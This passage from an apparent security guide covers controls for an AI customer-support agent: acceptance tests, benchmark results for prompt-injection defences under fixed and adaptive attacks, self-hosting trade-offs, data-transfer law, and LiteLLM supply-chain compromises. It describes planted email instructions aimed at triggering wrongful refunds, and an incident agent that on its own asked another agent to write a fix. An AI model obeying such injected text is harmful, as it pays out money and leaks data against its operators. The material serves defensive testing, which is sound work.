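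Howard's criticism of the history doesn't invalidate the controls, but a guide without sources gives no evidence that they work. Nor does a completed checklist, such as the tiered one in *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, which Valenzuela (2026) published for the training organisation SANS.

### Acceptance tests for the support agent

The newsletter Resilient Cyber distinguishes hard boundaries, which software enforces regardless of what the model does, from soft ones, which depend on the model's compliance. A single failure of a hard boundary means it has a defect that someone can find and repair, whereas a soft boundary will sometimes fail, so the organization needs to know how often.

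To test the hard boundaries, the shop should replace the language model with a short script that makes the forbidden calls. A real model might ignore the planted instruction, and then the testers wouldn't learn whether the gateway would have stopped the refund. They should use invented customers and a test account at the payment provider.

| Test | What the testers do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
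| Expired token | Request a correct €60 refund with a token that expired a minute ago | The refund service refuses, and the log gives the reason |
| Another customer's order | Request a refund for an order that belongs to someone else | The gateway refuses and alerts an investigator, and no employee can approve the request |
| Planted instruction | Send an email with hidden text, then have the script request refunds on twenty of the customer's orders | The shop pays at most one refund, on the order in the case, and refuses the other requests |
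| Unlisted destination | From inside the sandbox, try to reach an outside test server by name and by numerical address | Neither the connection nor the name lookup gets out, and the proxy logs its refusals |
| Control plane offline | Cut the gateway's connection, then request a refund and an order lookup | The gateway holds the refund. Lookups work for 30 minutes and then stop |
| Stop order | Suspend the agent while it has a valid token and an open connection | The gateway holds new calls, the refund service rejects the token, the firewall closes the connection, and the sandbox freezes with its memory intact |

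The planted-instruction test confirms that the loss stays within the limit the shop has chosen, not that the agent recognises fraud.

A gateway that blocked every request would pass most of these tests, so each test needs a matching legitimate request that should succeed. The same €60 refund should go through with a valid token, and the parcel agent should still be able to reach the courier's records.

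The shop should repeat the tests after every change, including a change of model. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to incidents. In November 2025, the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause and, before any human had arrived, asked another agent to write a fix. A person still had to review the code before it went into production, so the control worked. But a test based on what the older model tended to do would have missed the agent's request to another agent.

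Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, advises companies to ask which controls suppliers can demonstrate in the companies' own systems. For the shop, that could mean watching a supplier suspend an agent halfway through a case.

### How whole systems perform against prompt injection

Scripted acceptance tests don't measure how often an attacker succeeds against a real model and its defences together. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this for ten defences and five models. It first used the fixed attack that comes with the AgentDojo benchmark, then had another language model revise the malicious text over six rounds, told only whether earlier versions had succeeded.

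For agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and easily misled model, selected results were:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Removes text that resembles a malicious instruction | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls to a plan based on the user's request, and uses a model to detect conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
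| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules that a model writes for the task | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Checks where the sensitive inputs of a tool call came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before reading untrusted data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The defences that restrict actions worked much better than PIGuard, which is designed to recognise malicious text. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but missed adapted ones that resembled ordinary business data. CaMeL stopped every attack, but its agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as an undefended one. Other tests have also found that CaMeL reduces task completion.

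Good results on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, an agent defended by Progent completed only 6.7% of tasks, while an undefended agent completed 46.7%. An agent defended by ROPE completed 43.3%, and adapted attacks succeeded in 2.9% of cases. Ma and several of the other researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

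A defence's benefit also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, adapted attacks succeeded in 1.8% of cases. DRIFT reduced that to 1.5% but cut completed tasks from 70.2% to 45.6%. The shop should first test its chosen model without the defence, or it may credit the defence with the model's own resistance.

Progent has had a separate test. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, ran it three times with a small open model:

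| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The adapted attack succeeded less often than the fixed one, perhaps because disguising the instruction made the agent less likely to follow it. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one such attack and acknowledge that its low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In one of the three groups of tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so that group couldn't show whether Progent helped.

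Results also depend on how successes are counted. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, reported that attacks compromised the agent 19.6% of the time when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when a fixed check did. The gap was much wider for ordinary work with no attack present, where GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks according to the language model and 37.5% according to automated checks. The shop should count refunds in the payment record instead of asking a model whether the case went well.

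### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A defence tested against a fixed set of attacks can learn to recognise their wording rather than attacks in general, and its developers may not notice. Real attackers can see that an attack has failed and try something else.

Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than those in a fixed benchmark. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Attacks on it had a reported success rate of 2% on the fixed AgentDojo benchmark. Adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time, according to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of that research. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise found that adapted attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had been among the strongest on fixed tests.

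A failed attempt to adapt an attack is weak evidence that a defence works if the search for a better attack had no useful feedback. *RAISED* (2026) reports attempts to optimise attacks against its defence in which the optimiser received no such feedback. The paper rightly excludes those runs from its evidence and claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

Test results also depend on the attacker's ability. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used groups of cooperating AI agents to attack models in 100 invented scenarios. They switched off Google's protections outside the model and gave the attacks harmless goals, such as an unrelated tool call. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when three weaker models led the attack with up to 150 attempts. When another copy of Gemini 4 Argon led it, the model resisted in 87%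 of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after the full 320.

A defence that passes today's test may fail when attackers get a better model, even if nothing at the shop has changed. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't rely on training models to resist injection, and that they need other layers of defence.

The choice of test tasks can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Ma and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded more often when the user left the choice of action to outside text. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified everything, but in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document or web page required. "Handle this complaint" is closer to the second kind of task, so a support department that tests its agent only with precise requests will overestimate how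 well its defence works.

### What a small test can prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to trick the agent and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. It is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, or about 1% for 300 attempts.

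| Attempts without a success | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 42 | 6.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the success rate could be as high as 1%, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails could expect up to ten successes. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 7%, or up to 103 false alarms a day across the support agent's 1,500 tool calls. This limit holds only if the 42 actions were independent and resembled everyday work.

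Adaptive attackers violate the assumption that attempts are independent, because they learn from each failure. They also choose their attempts rather than drawing them at random from the shop's test set. An attacker could find harmless actions that trigger alarms, then repeat them until employees stop paying attention.

Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from a test in which attackers adapted to the model's responses. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been about 99%. Some cases evidently withstood repeated attacks better than others, so the success rate for one attempt couldn't predict how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

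*CounterSteer* (2026) evaluates a defence that adjusts a model's internal signals, and its results show how much the attack success rate depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per case. In one test, attackers had up to 24 attempts at each of 18 cases and broke three, which is about 0.7% of attempts but 17% of cases. With so few cases, the published 95% interval for the per-case rate runs from 5.8% to 39.2%.

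The shop should count cases too. It could give testers who know the refund policy 150 attempts at each of 60 invented complaints, and record how many complaints lead to a wrongful payment and how much each success cost. If none do, the upper limit on the share of complaints that could is still about 5%, and that limit applies only to attackers with similar skill, models and budgets.

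## What self-hosting gains

A refund limit should pass the same tests whether the control plane runs in the shop's server room or in a vendor's cloud. But the location affects which outsiders can read the shop's records, change its rules or switch off its agent. Companies that sell self-hosted software promise more than this, and a customer can get some of what they promise without self-hosting.

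### Four ways to host an agent's controls

In a vendor-hosted setup, the vendor runs the control plane and the gateways in its own cloud, and the agent's calls pass through them. In a hybrid setup, the vendor runs only the control plane, while the customer runs the gateways and the workers, the programs that carry out the agent's tasks and connect to private databases. An organisation that self-hosts runs all of these parts on infrastructure it controls. It can also disconnect the whole installation from outside networks, but then the language model has to run on that infrastructure too.

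The infrastructure a company controls can include rented servers. AgentHouse, an agent platform, calls itself self-hosted because customers deploy it in their own Amazon Web Services accounts, although Amazon still operates the machines.

For the support agent, the four arrangements would typically look like this. The first three columns are for a model that runs at an outside provider.

| | Vendor-hosted | Hybrid | Self-hosted | Cut off |
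|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Pass through the vendor's gateway to the model provider. Both can read them, and the vendor can alter them | Pass through the shop's gateway to the model provider, which can read them | As in a hybrid | Stay on the shop's model server. Only the shop can read them |
| Tool results | Pass through the vendor's gateway, then go to the model provider in the next prompt | Pass through the shop's gateway, then go to the model provider | As in a hybrid | Stay in the shop's systems |
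| Credentials for the shop's systems | In the vendor's broker. The vendor can use them | In the shop's broker. The vendor can't read them, but its policies affect their use | In the shop's broker, under the shop's policies | As in self-hosting |
| Policies | In the vendor's store. The shop and the vendor can change them | In the vendor's store, with a copy at the gateway. The vendor can change them unless the shop signs them | In the shop's store. Only its administrators can change them | As in self-hosting |
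| Records | In the vendor's store. The vendor can read and delete them | Full records at the shop and summaries at the vendor. Each can read and delete what it holds | In the shop's store. Only its administrators can read or delete them | As in self-hosting |

Products differ, so a buyer should trace one request through the design. Airlock, a vendor that connects agents to company databases, offers both a hybrid and a self-hosted version. In both, a worker in the customer's network holds the database password and masks sensitive values. Airlock promises in *Self-hosting the control plane* that the control plane never receives raw database rows. By default, however, database queries and masked results pass through the control plane's memory, which in the hybrid version is on the vendor's server. Airlock plans to add end-to-end encryption to address this.

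Self-hosting Airlock keeps data about each call, such as the tool's name and the outcome, in the customer's account. The customer also doesn't share a server with others and decides when to install a new version. Airlock still tells most readers to choose its hosted service, because self-hosting doesn't change who sees customers' rows.

### Six claimed gains

Stacklok, which sells self-hosted control planes, argues that they keep policies, credentials and audit records inside the customer's environment. Its *Who actually needs a self-hosted AI control plane?* recommends self-hosting for regulated organisations and for those whose agents handle customer records, patient data or source code. It accepts that a vendor's cloud is a good choice for agents that handle marketing content or public documents, and for companies without a team to run infrastructure.

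Stacklok compares self-hosting with a service in which traffic and credentials flow through the vendor's systems. A comparison with a hybrid leaves a smaller difference:

| Claimed gain | What a hybrid already gives | What self-hosting adds |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of data and credentials | Credentials and full tool results stay with the shop, if calls don't pass through the vendor | Policies and summaries stay there too |
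| No vendor in the trust boundary | Partial protection, if the shop signs its own policies | The vendor no longer operates any part, but still writes the code |
| Records under the shop's own retention rules | Control of the full records | Control of the summaries |
| Reach into private systems | Full access through the workers | Nothing |
| Operation when the vendor fails | Continued work until the cached policy expires | Continued work, and the ability to change policy |
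| Freedom to inspect and change the code | Only for the gateway and workers, if the licence allows it | The same for the control plane |

Access to private systems is the weakest reason to self-host. Airlock's worker opens an outbound connection to the control plane, so the customer doesn't have to allow inbound connections from the vendor through its firewall. The control plane sends queries back over this connection, so the worker needs its own limits, such as read-only access to a few tables, in case an attacker takes over the control plane and sends malicious queries.

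The trust boundary is a better reason to self-host. In a hybrid setup, a vendor that can edit the policy store could raise the shop's refund limit, and so could anyone who broke into the vendor's systems. The shop can prevent this by signing its policies with a key the vendor doesn't have. The vendor could still fail to deliver a stop order, so the shop's employees also need a way to stop the agent directly at the gateway.

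Self-hosting ends the vendor's access to the running system, but the vendor still supplies the code. An attacker who tampers with a release can reach every customer who installs it. Kubiya's start command, for example, installs the latest version from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, unless the administrator specifies another. The sample container in its documentation uses the same command, so a restart could load code the customer hasn't tested. The customer should specify a fixed version and change it only after testing the new one.

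The licence determines whether a customer can inspect and change the code. WSO2's open-source control plane allows both. Airlock supplies its control plane as a signed image from a private registry during the beta period, so a customer can keep an old version but depends on Airlock for a new one. Stacklok says customers can use kubectl, the standard tool for managing Kubernetes, to check where everything runs and what can leave. Kubectl shows which programs are running and which network rules administrators have set, but not what a program does with the data it receives or whether the network plugin enforces the rules.

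Controlling retention also takes some work. If a vendor stores the records, the vendor must be able to delete letters sooner than the structured entries and must delete its backups on time. If the shop stores them, it may have to write the deletion program itself. Airlock's audit log, for example, grows without limit because its retention settings aren't finished. A self-hosting shop also still needs someone outside the shop to hold the newest fingerprint of its hash chain.

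A vendor can fail through an outage, a bankruptcy or a dispute that closes the customer's account. A hybrid can survive a short outage if its gateways work from a cached policy, but not if every call passes through the vendor, as in Airlock's design, where stopping the control plane disconnects all the workers. A bankruptcy matters more because a hybrid customer could no longer register agents or change their rules. A self-hosting customer could keep using the last version, without security fixes, while looking for a replacement. But some commercial software stops working when it can't reach the vendor's licence server, which buyers can check by blocking the connection during a trial.

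### Self-hosting is not zero trust

Stacklok reassures customers that with its product, "Agents live inside the perimeter you already defend." This comes close to the trust in network location that zero trust rejects. The product may be stricter than the slogan, since Stacklok says its workloads refuse connections by default. The danger is that a customer relaxes other controls because the agent is "inside".

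Self-hosting the control plane in its own cluster would make the shop less secure if the shop then let the order database accept any request from that cluster without a token. An attacker who took over the attachment software with a malicious PDF could then read every order. When a vendor hosted the control plane, the database required a credential for each request because the requests came from outside.

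Software defaults can cause similar problems. Kubiya's server listens on all of the machine's network addresses unless an administrator restricts it. Airlock protects its administrative functions with a single token that it calls equivalent to root, the account with unlimited power over a computer. Airlock's status page requires no login and shows how many workers each customer account has connected. An administrator might accept these defaults on a private network because outsiders can't reach the server, but a hijacked program on the same network can.

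The shop can test for misplaced trust by requesting order 48213 without a token from a machine inside the cluster. The database should reject the request, as it would reject one from the public internet. A vendor-hosted system that passes this test is closer to zero trust than a self-hosted one that fails it.

### The prompts still leave

Self-hosting the control plane doesn't change where the model runs. Stacklok lists two routes out of the customer's cluster, one for tool traffic and one for model traffic. If an outside provider runs the model, the model traffic route carries much of the data that self-hosting was supposed to protect.

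In the broken lamp example, the provider receives the customer's name, purchase and complaint, and probably her address. The gateway could replace the name and address with placeholders and restore them in the reply. Private details in the complaint are harder to remove, because they may be the reason the customer wants a refund. The shop can negotiate how long the provider stores prompts, but it has to run the model itself to keep them from reaching the provider at all.

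### Running an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers that result from training), so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. An organization keeps its prompts in-house only if it runs the model on its own machines. If it rents the same model from a hosting company, the prompts go to that company.

Open-weight models are less capable than the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which compares models from different years on a common scale, and finds the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the results were:

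| Model | Score | Days behind on 3 December | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the proprietary leader | 368 | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader | 337 | 93 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model | 323 | 177 | 175 |

The lag grows by one day for every day without a better open-weight release, which explains the increase for Kimi since 4 November. Raschka notes that AI laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A company that wants a US model instead of the Chinese-made Kimi currently gives up about three more months of progress. Running Kimi on the company's own hardware doesn't in itself send data to China, but the company may still worry about behaviour the developer built into the model.

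Other measurements give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks made after January 2025, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Public tests may therefore make open-weight models look better than they are on unfamiliar work.

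Open models' lag of a few months behind closed ones probably matters little for a support agent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and answering a complaint takes minutes. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts growing use of open models for repetitive automation.

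These comparisons measure general ability or hacking skill, not resistance to prompt injection. The shop should therefore test the open-weight model against the same adaptive attacks as its current model before switching.

Another advantage of running the model is that a provider can't update it without the shop's knowledge, so the shop's test results remain valid until the shop changes the model or something around it. But the shop loses any attack filters and monitoring that the provider applied, and may have to build its own.

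Published weights reveal less about a model than published source code reveals about a program. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An organisation that hosts such a model can test how it behaves, but can't trace that behaviour to its training.

The support agent can't be completely cut off from outside networks, even with a local model, because it has to receive emails and send payments. An agent that searches a fixed collection of confidential documents is a better candidate for isolation.

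### EU rules on sending data abroad

Stacklok argues that banks, healthcare systems and defence contractors often can't send sensitive data through a vendor's cloud. The legal texts support this claim much better for classified defence work than for banking or ordinary personal data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but it doesn't require a company to keep the data on its own machines, or even within the EU. It provides several ways to make transfers lawful. One is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard. The Commission adopted one for the United States on 10 July 2023, which covers companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Companies can also use a contract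 with standard clauses that the Commission has approved.

This permission could disappear. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier frameworks, in 2015 and 2020, because of US surveillance practices (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). A lower EU court upheld the current framework in September 2025, but the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed, asking the Court of Justice to annul the adequacy decision (notice of appeal, EUR-Lex).

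The US Supreme Court has since raised a second doubt by upholding, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* describes the ruling as a serious blow to such transfers, and the EU's data protection authorities asked the European Commission for a review. EU and US officials disagree with noyb, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). In November the framework was still in force, with more than 3,700 participants. A European Commission official said the ruling doesn't affect standard clauses.

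Self-hosting in Europe is therefore convenient but not required. It would leave the shop with one fewer transfer to rearrange if the framework were invalidated. But if the agent still sends prompts to a model provider in the United States, the shop needs a legal basis for that transfer no matter who hosts the control plane.

### The CLOUD Act and US surveillance

The core provision of the US CLOUD Act of 2018, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (GovInfo), applies to providers of communication and computing services. They must disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" when US law requires it, wherever the data is located. A US vendor therefore can't put the shop's records beyond the reach of American investigators by storing them in Frankfurt.

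Choosing a European vendor doesn't necessarily avoid US jurisdiction. The U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) that a foreign company may fall under US jurisdiction if it has sufficient contacts with the country, for example because it directs its services at American customers.

If the shop self-hosts on its own hardware, no vendor holds the records. The shop is probably outside this provision, since the Justice Department says a company isn't a provider merely because it has some interaction with the internet, as certain e-commerce sites do. Investigators could still use other legal means against a shop under US jurisdiction, but they would have to approach the shop, so it would know about the request. A provider may tell its customer about a request unless a judge forbids it, and the department's policy generally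 limits such bans to one year.

The Justice Department stresses that a warrant for the contents of communications requires an independent judge and probable cause. Intelligence agencies don't need a search warrant for each order under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to an opinion by University of Cologne legal scholars for Germany's interior ministry. A special court instead approves the general conditions once a year. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reports that the scholars concluded US authorities have extensive access even to data stored in European data centres.

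Encryption can protect stored data if the customer alone has the key. A legal opinion published by the Canton of Bern in Switzerland concludes that public authorities there may use a US cloud provider for personal data only on this condition, even if the servers are in Switzerland. Encryption works this way for archived records, but a vendor's control plane has to read the policies and requests it evaluates. An authority under such a rule may therefore have to run the control plane itself or use a provider that isn't subject to US law.

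In February 2026, a Swiss health ministry tender for a health-data system required infrastructure that does not depend technically or legally on foreign jurisdictions, according to a briefing on Mondaq. Every option carries some risk, according to the same briefing, including running everything on the organisation's own premises.

### What DORA requires of financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms use outside technology providers. It doesn't apply to the online shop, but it would apply to a bank with a similar support agent. The articles on outside providers, published on EUR-Lex, regulate outsourcing without forbidding it:

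| Article | Requirement | Consequence for a bank with a vendor-hosted control plane |
|---|---|---|
| 28(1) | The firm remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations | The bank can't shift its duties to the vendor by contract |
| 28(8) | For critical or important functions, the firm has tested plans for leaving the provider | The bank must be able to move its policies and records to another vendor or bring them in-house |
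| 29(2) | For those functions, the firm considers the provider's possible bankruptcy and, for a non-EU provider, data protection and law enforcement abroad | The bank examines these risks before it signs |
| 30(2) | The contract specifies where the provider stores data and how it returns the data if it fails | The bank can insist on storage in the EU but doesn't have to |
| 30(3) | For critical or important functions, the firm has rights of access, inspection and audit | The bank or its supervisor can examine the vendor's controls |
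| 31(12) | A non-EU provider that supervisors have designated as critical to the financial sector must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months | The bank may have to leave a designated vendor that doesn't comply |

Self-hosting makes it easier for a bank to inspect the system and to leave the vendor. Stacklok argues that auditors can't examine a black box in someone else's cloud, but for critical or important functions, DORA requires contracts that give them that access. A small bank may find it hard to negotiate such a contract or use its rights effectively. If the bank runs the control plane on rented cloud servers, it still needs a DORA-compliant contract with the cloud company.

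### Classified work

US rules for classified work come closest to requiring local control. Under ISOO's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive*, the government agency gives the contractor a security specification for each contract, covering where the contractor will access or store classified information and any limits on sending it elsewhere. The contractor therefore can't choose a cloud service for that information on its own.

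The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), on eCFR, also requires contractors that store classified material at their own sites to have a system to deter and detect its unauthorised removal. The government also assesses and authorises their computer systems, through a process that DCSA (2020), the US defence agency that oversees these contractors, sets out in a separate manual.

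A contractor whose agent reads classified documents needs a system that the government has authorised for that information, often one with no connection to outside networks. This rules out an ordinary vendor's control plane and commercial models on the public internet. The contractor may not have to own the system, since Amazon and Microsoft operate separate cloud regions for classified US government work. If the contractor hosts its own control plane, the government must authorise it before use.

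## What self-hosting costs, and how to decide

A contractor with classified documents may have little choice about where its control plane runs. Most other organisations have to weigh the benefits of self-hosting against the work a vendor would otherwise do for them.

### The work that moves to the organisation

Announcements of self-hosted control planes leave out the cost of running them, according to an article by nate, whose employer, Zuplo, sells a managed alternative. The article lists tasks such as patching a Kubernetes cluster, renewing certificates and storing audit logs, but doesn't give the hours they take or what they cost. Documentation for self-hosted products describes much of the same work.

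Installation is the easy part. Airlock estimates one to two hours to set up its control plane on a customer's infrastructure, against about five minutes to join the hosted version. Kubiya requires only 2 GB of memory, plus a PostgreSQL database. The lasting work is in these duties:

| Duty | What it needs in practice |
|---|---|
| Upgrades | A test installation, a full run of the acceptance tests, and a way back to the old version |
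| Security fixes | A list of every component and its version, someone who reads security advisories every working day, and permission to interrupt service for an urgent fix |
| Key management | Replacement dates for certificates, signing keys and administrator tokens, and a rehearsed way to replace them all after a theft |
| Backups | Nightly copies under a separate account, and a trial restoration every few months |
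| On-call staff | Someone who can answer an alert at any hour and has the authority to stop an agent |
| Scaling | Load measurements, and extra gateway and database capacity before the Christmas season |
| Evidence for auditors | Dated records of fixes, policy changes, access reviews and trial restorations |

Operators may need a backup to undo an upgrade. Airlock's customers can safely go back to an earlier minor version, but a major upgrade changes the stored data, and they can only reverse that by restoring a backup. Kubiya's server updates its database automatically at start-up, so operators have to make the backup before starting the new version.

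Restoring a backup also undoes any changes made since it was taken. If the shop suspends an agent in the morning and restores the previous night's backup that afternoon, the registry will list the agent as active again. Staff should keep the current list of suspended agents separately and apply it before reconnecting the gateways.

Key management can interrupt service too. Airlock recommends replacing its administrator token about every 90 days and whenever an administrator leaves, and each replacement restarts the control plane. One storage volume holds both its private key and the register of workers, so a company that loses the volume without a backup has to register every worker again.

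On-call cover is usually the largest expense. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person present at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each. Standby from home is cheaper, but a rota of four still puts each person on call every fourth week.

### The patching burden in 2026

Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* on the French technology site Clubic, reported that more than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded since January, over twice the total for 2025. The count comes from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, puts the count at 100,222 on 13 November, or about 316 a day. Another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning.

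Almost all of these flaws are in software the shop doesn't use, but somebody has to identify the exceptions. Attackers have exploited only 1,363 of the flaws, or about 1.4%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, and that this number was growing more slowly than the total number of flaws. The work of sorting through flaws has therefore grown faster than the work of making urgent repairs.

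Urgent repairs leave less time, however. For flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, so an 80-day deadline would be too late for half of them. Cornelißen also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which observed that 88% of attacks using published demonstration code began within 48 hours of its release.

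In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let the rest wait. An agency sets its deadline by asking four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the system from the internet?
- Have attackers already exploited the flaw?
- Can they automate the whole attack?
- Would they gain partial or full control?

In the worst case, the agency has three days and must also check whether an attacker has already got in. CISA strongly encourages other organisations to adopt similar rules, according to Inside Privacy. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for US government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December. An approved vendor does this work for its customers as part of the service, but a self-hosting company needs staff who can do it, even over a holiday weekend.

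### Why the gateway comes first

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, gives programs a common interface to many language models and manages the keys for them. In late April 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM days after its disclosure, without needing valid credentials (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*).

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that CISA later confirmed attacks on a second flaw. Combined with a flaw in another component, this flaw let outsiders run any command on the gateway's machine. They could gain the keys for model providers, other stored secrets, and a route into connected systems (The Hacker News, 2026).

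By September, attackers were targeting decoy LiteLLM and MCP servers that the security company Wiz had set up, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). In October, Palmer (2026) reported on two more flaws in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*. A company that updated its gateway only once a year would have spent months exposed to known attacks.

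A flaw in the gateway can expose every key it attaches to requests, including the payment key, while a flaw in an ordinary program mainly exposes that program's data. Keeping the gateway off the public internet helps, but an attack can still come from inside through a malicious attachment. The shop should therefore answer yes to CISA's question about exposure for any service an agent's sandbox can reach.

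For fixes of similar severity, a sensible order is therefore the gateways and credential broker first, then the authorisation server and the rest of the control plane, then the sandboxes.

Patching doesn't fix careless settings. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that nearly one in ten of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways scanned on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no login.

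### Two malicious releases of the same gateway

Updates can contain malicious code. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used in its build process. Attackers had compromised the scanner and apparently used stolen credentials to bypass LiteLLM's normal release procedure.

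The malicious code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and the SSH keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Loading the package was enough to start the theft, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026). FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, found that the malware also spread to Kubernetes clusters.

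Some victims may have installed LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can include it as a component. Those that didn't specify a version could receive the malicious one. The shop could have been exposed through the MCP server for its order database, even without running a LiteLLM gateway. Users of the official container image weren't affected because the image specified the exact version of each component. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service weren't affected either.

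In a second attack, on 21 October, the malicious version, 1.107.0, was this time published by the project's own release pipeline, to PyPI and LiteLLM's container registries (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM removed the file but never revoked the key, and in October an attacker used it to obtain a token that controlled all the project's code repositories.

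The package was on PyPI for about two hours and, according to Wiz, was downloaded about 49,000 times. The number of victims is uncertain because one company can download a package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could access.

A company that had pinned an older version, by setting its installer to accept only that one, would have avoided both attacks. Companies should also pin the file's cryptographic fingerprint, and pin the version and fingerprint of every component the gateway installs.

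Pinning only postpones the decision to upgrade, so the company also needs a waiting period. PyPI removed the malicious packages within hours both times, and a rule to wait a week before installing routine releases would have avoided them. But a week is too long to wait for a fix to a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. In that case, the company could run the new version for a few hours with fake credentials and no internet access while an engineer reads the changes.

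Signatures protect against only some attacks. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack. A signature check can reject a file that someone uploads outside the official process, but it offers little protection when an attacker controls that process, as in October, because the pipeline may sign the malicious version too.

An egress allowlist would have blocked the destination of the March theft. Short-lived credentials would also have helped in October, since a one-hour token would have expired before the attacker tested it.

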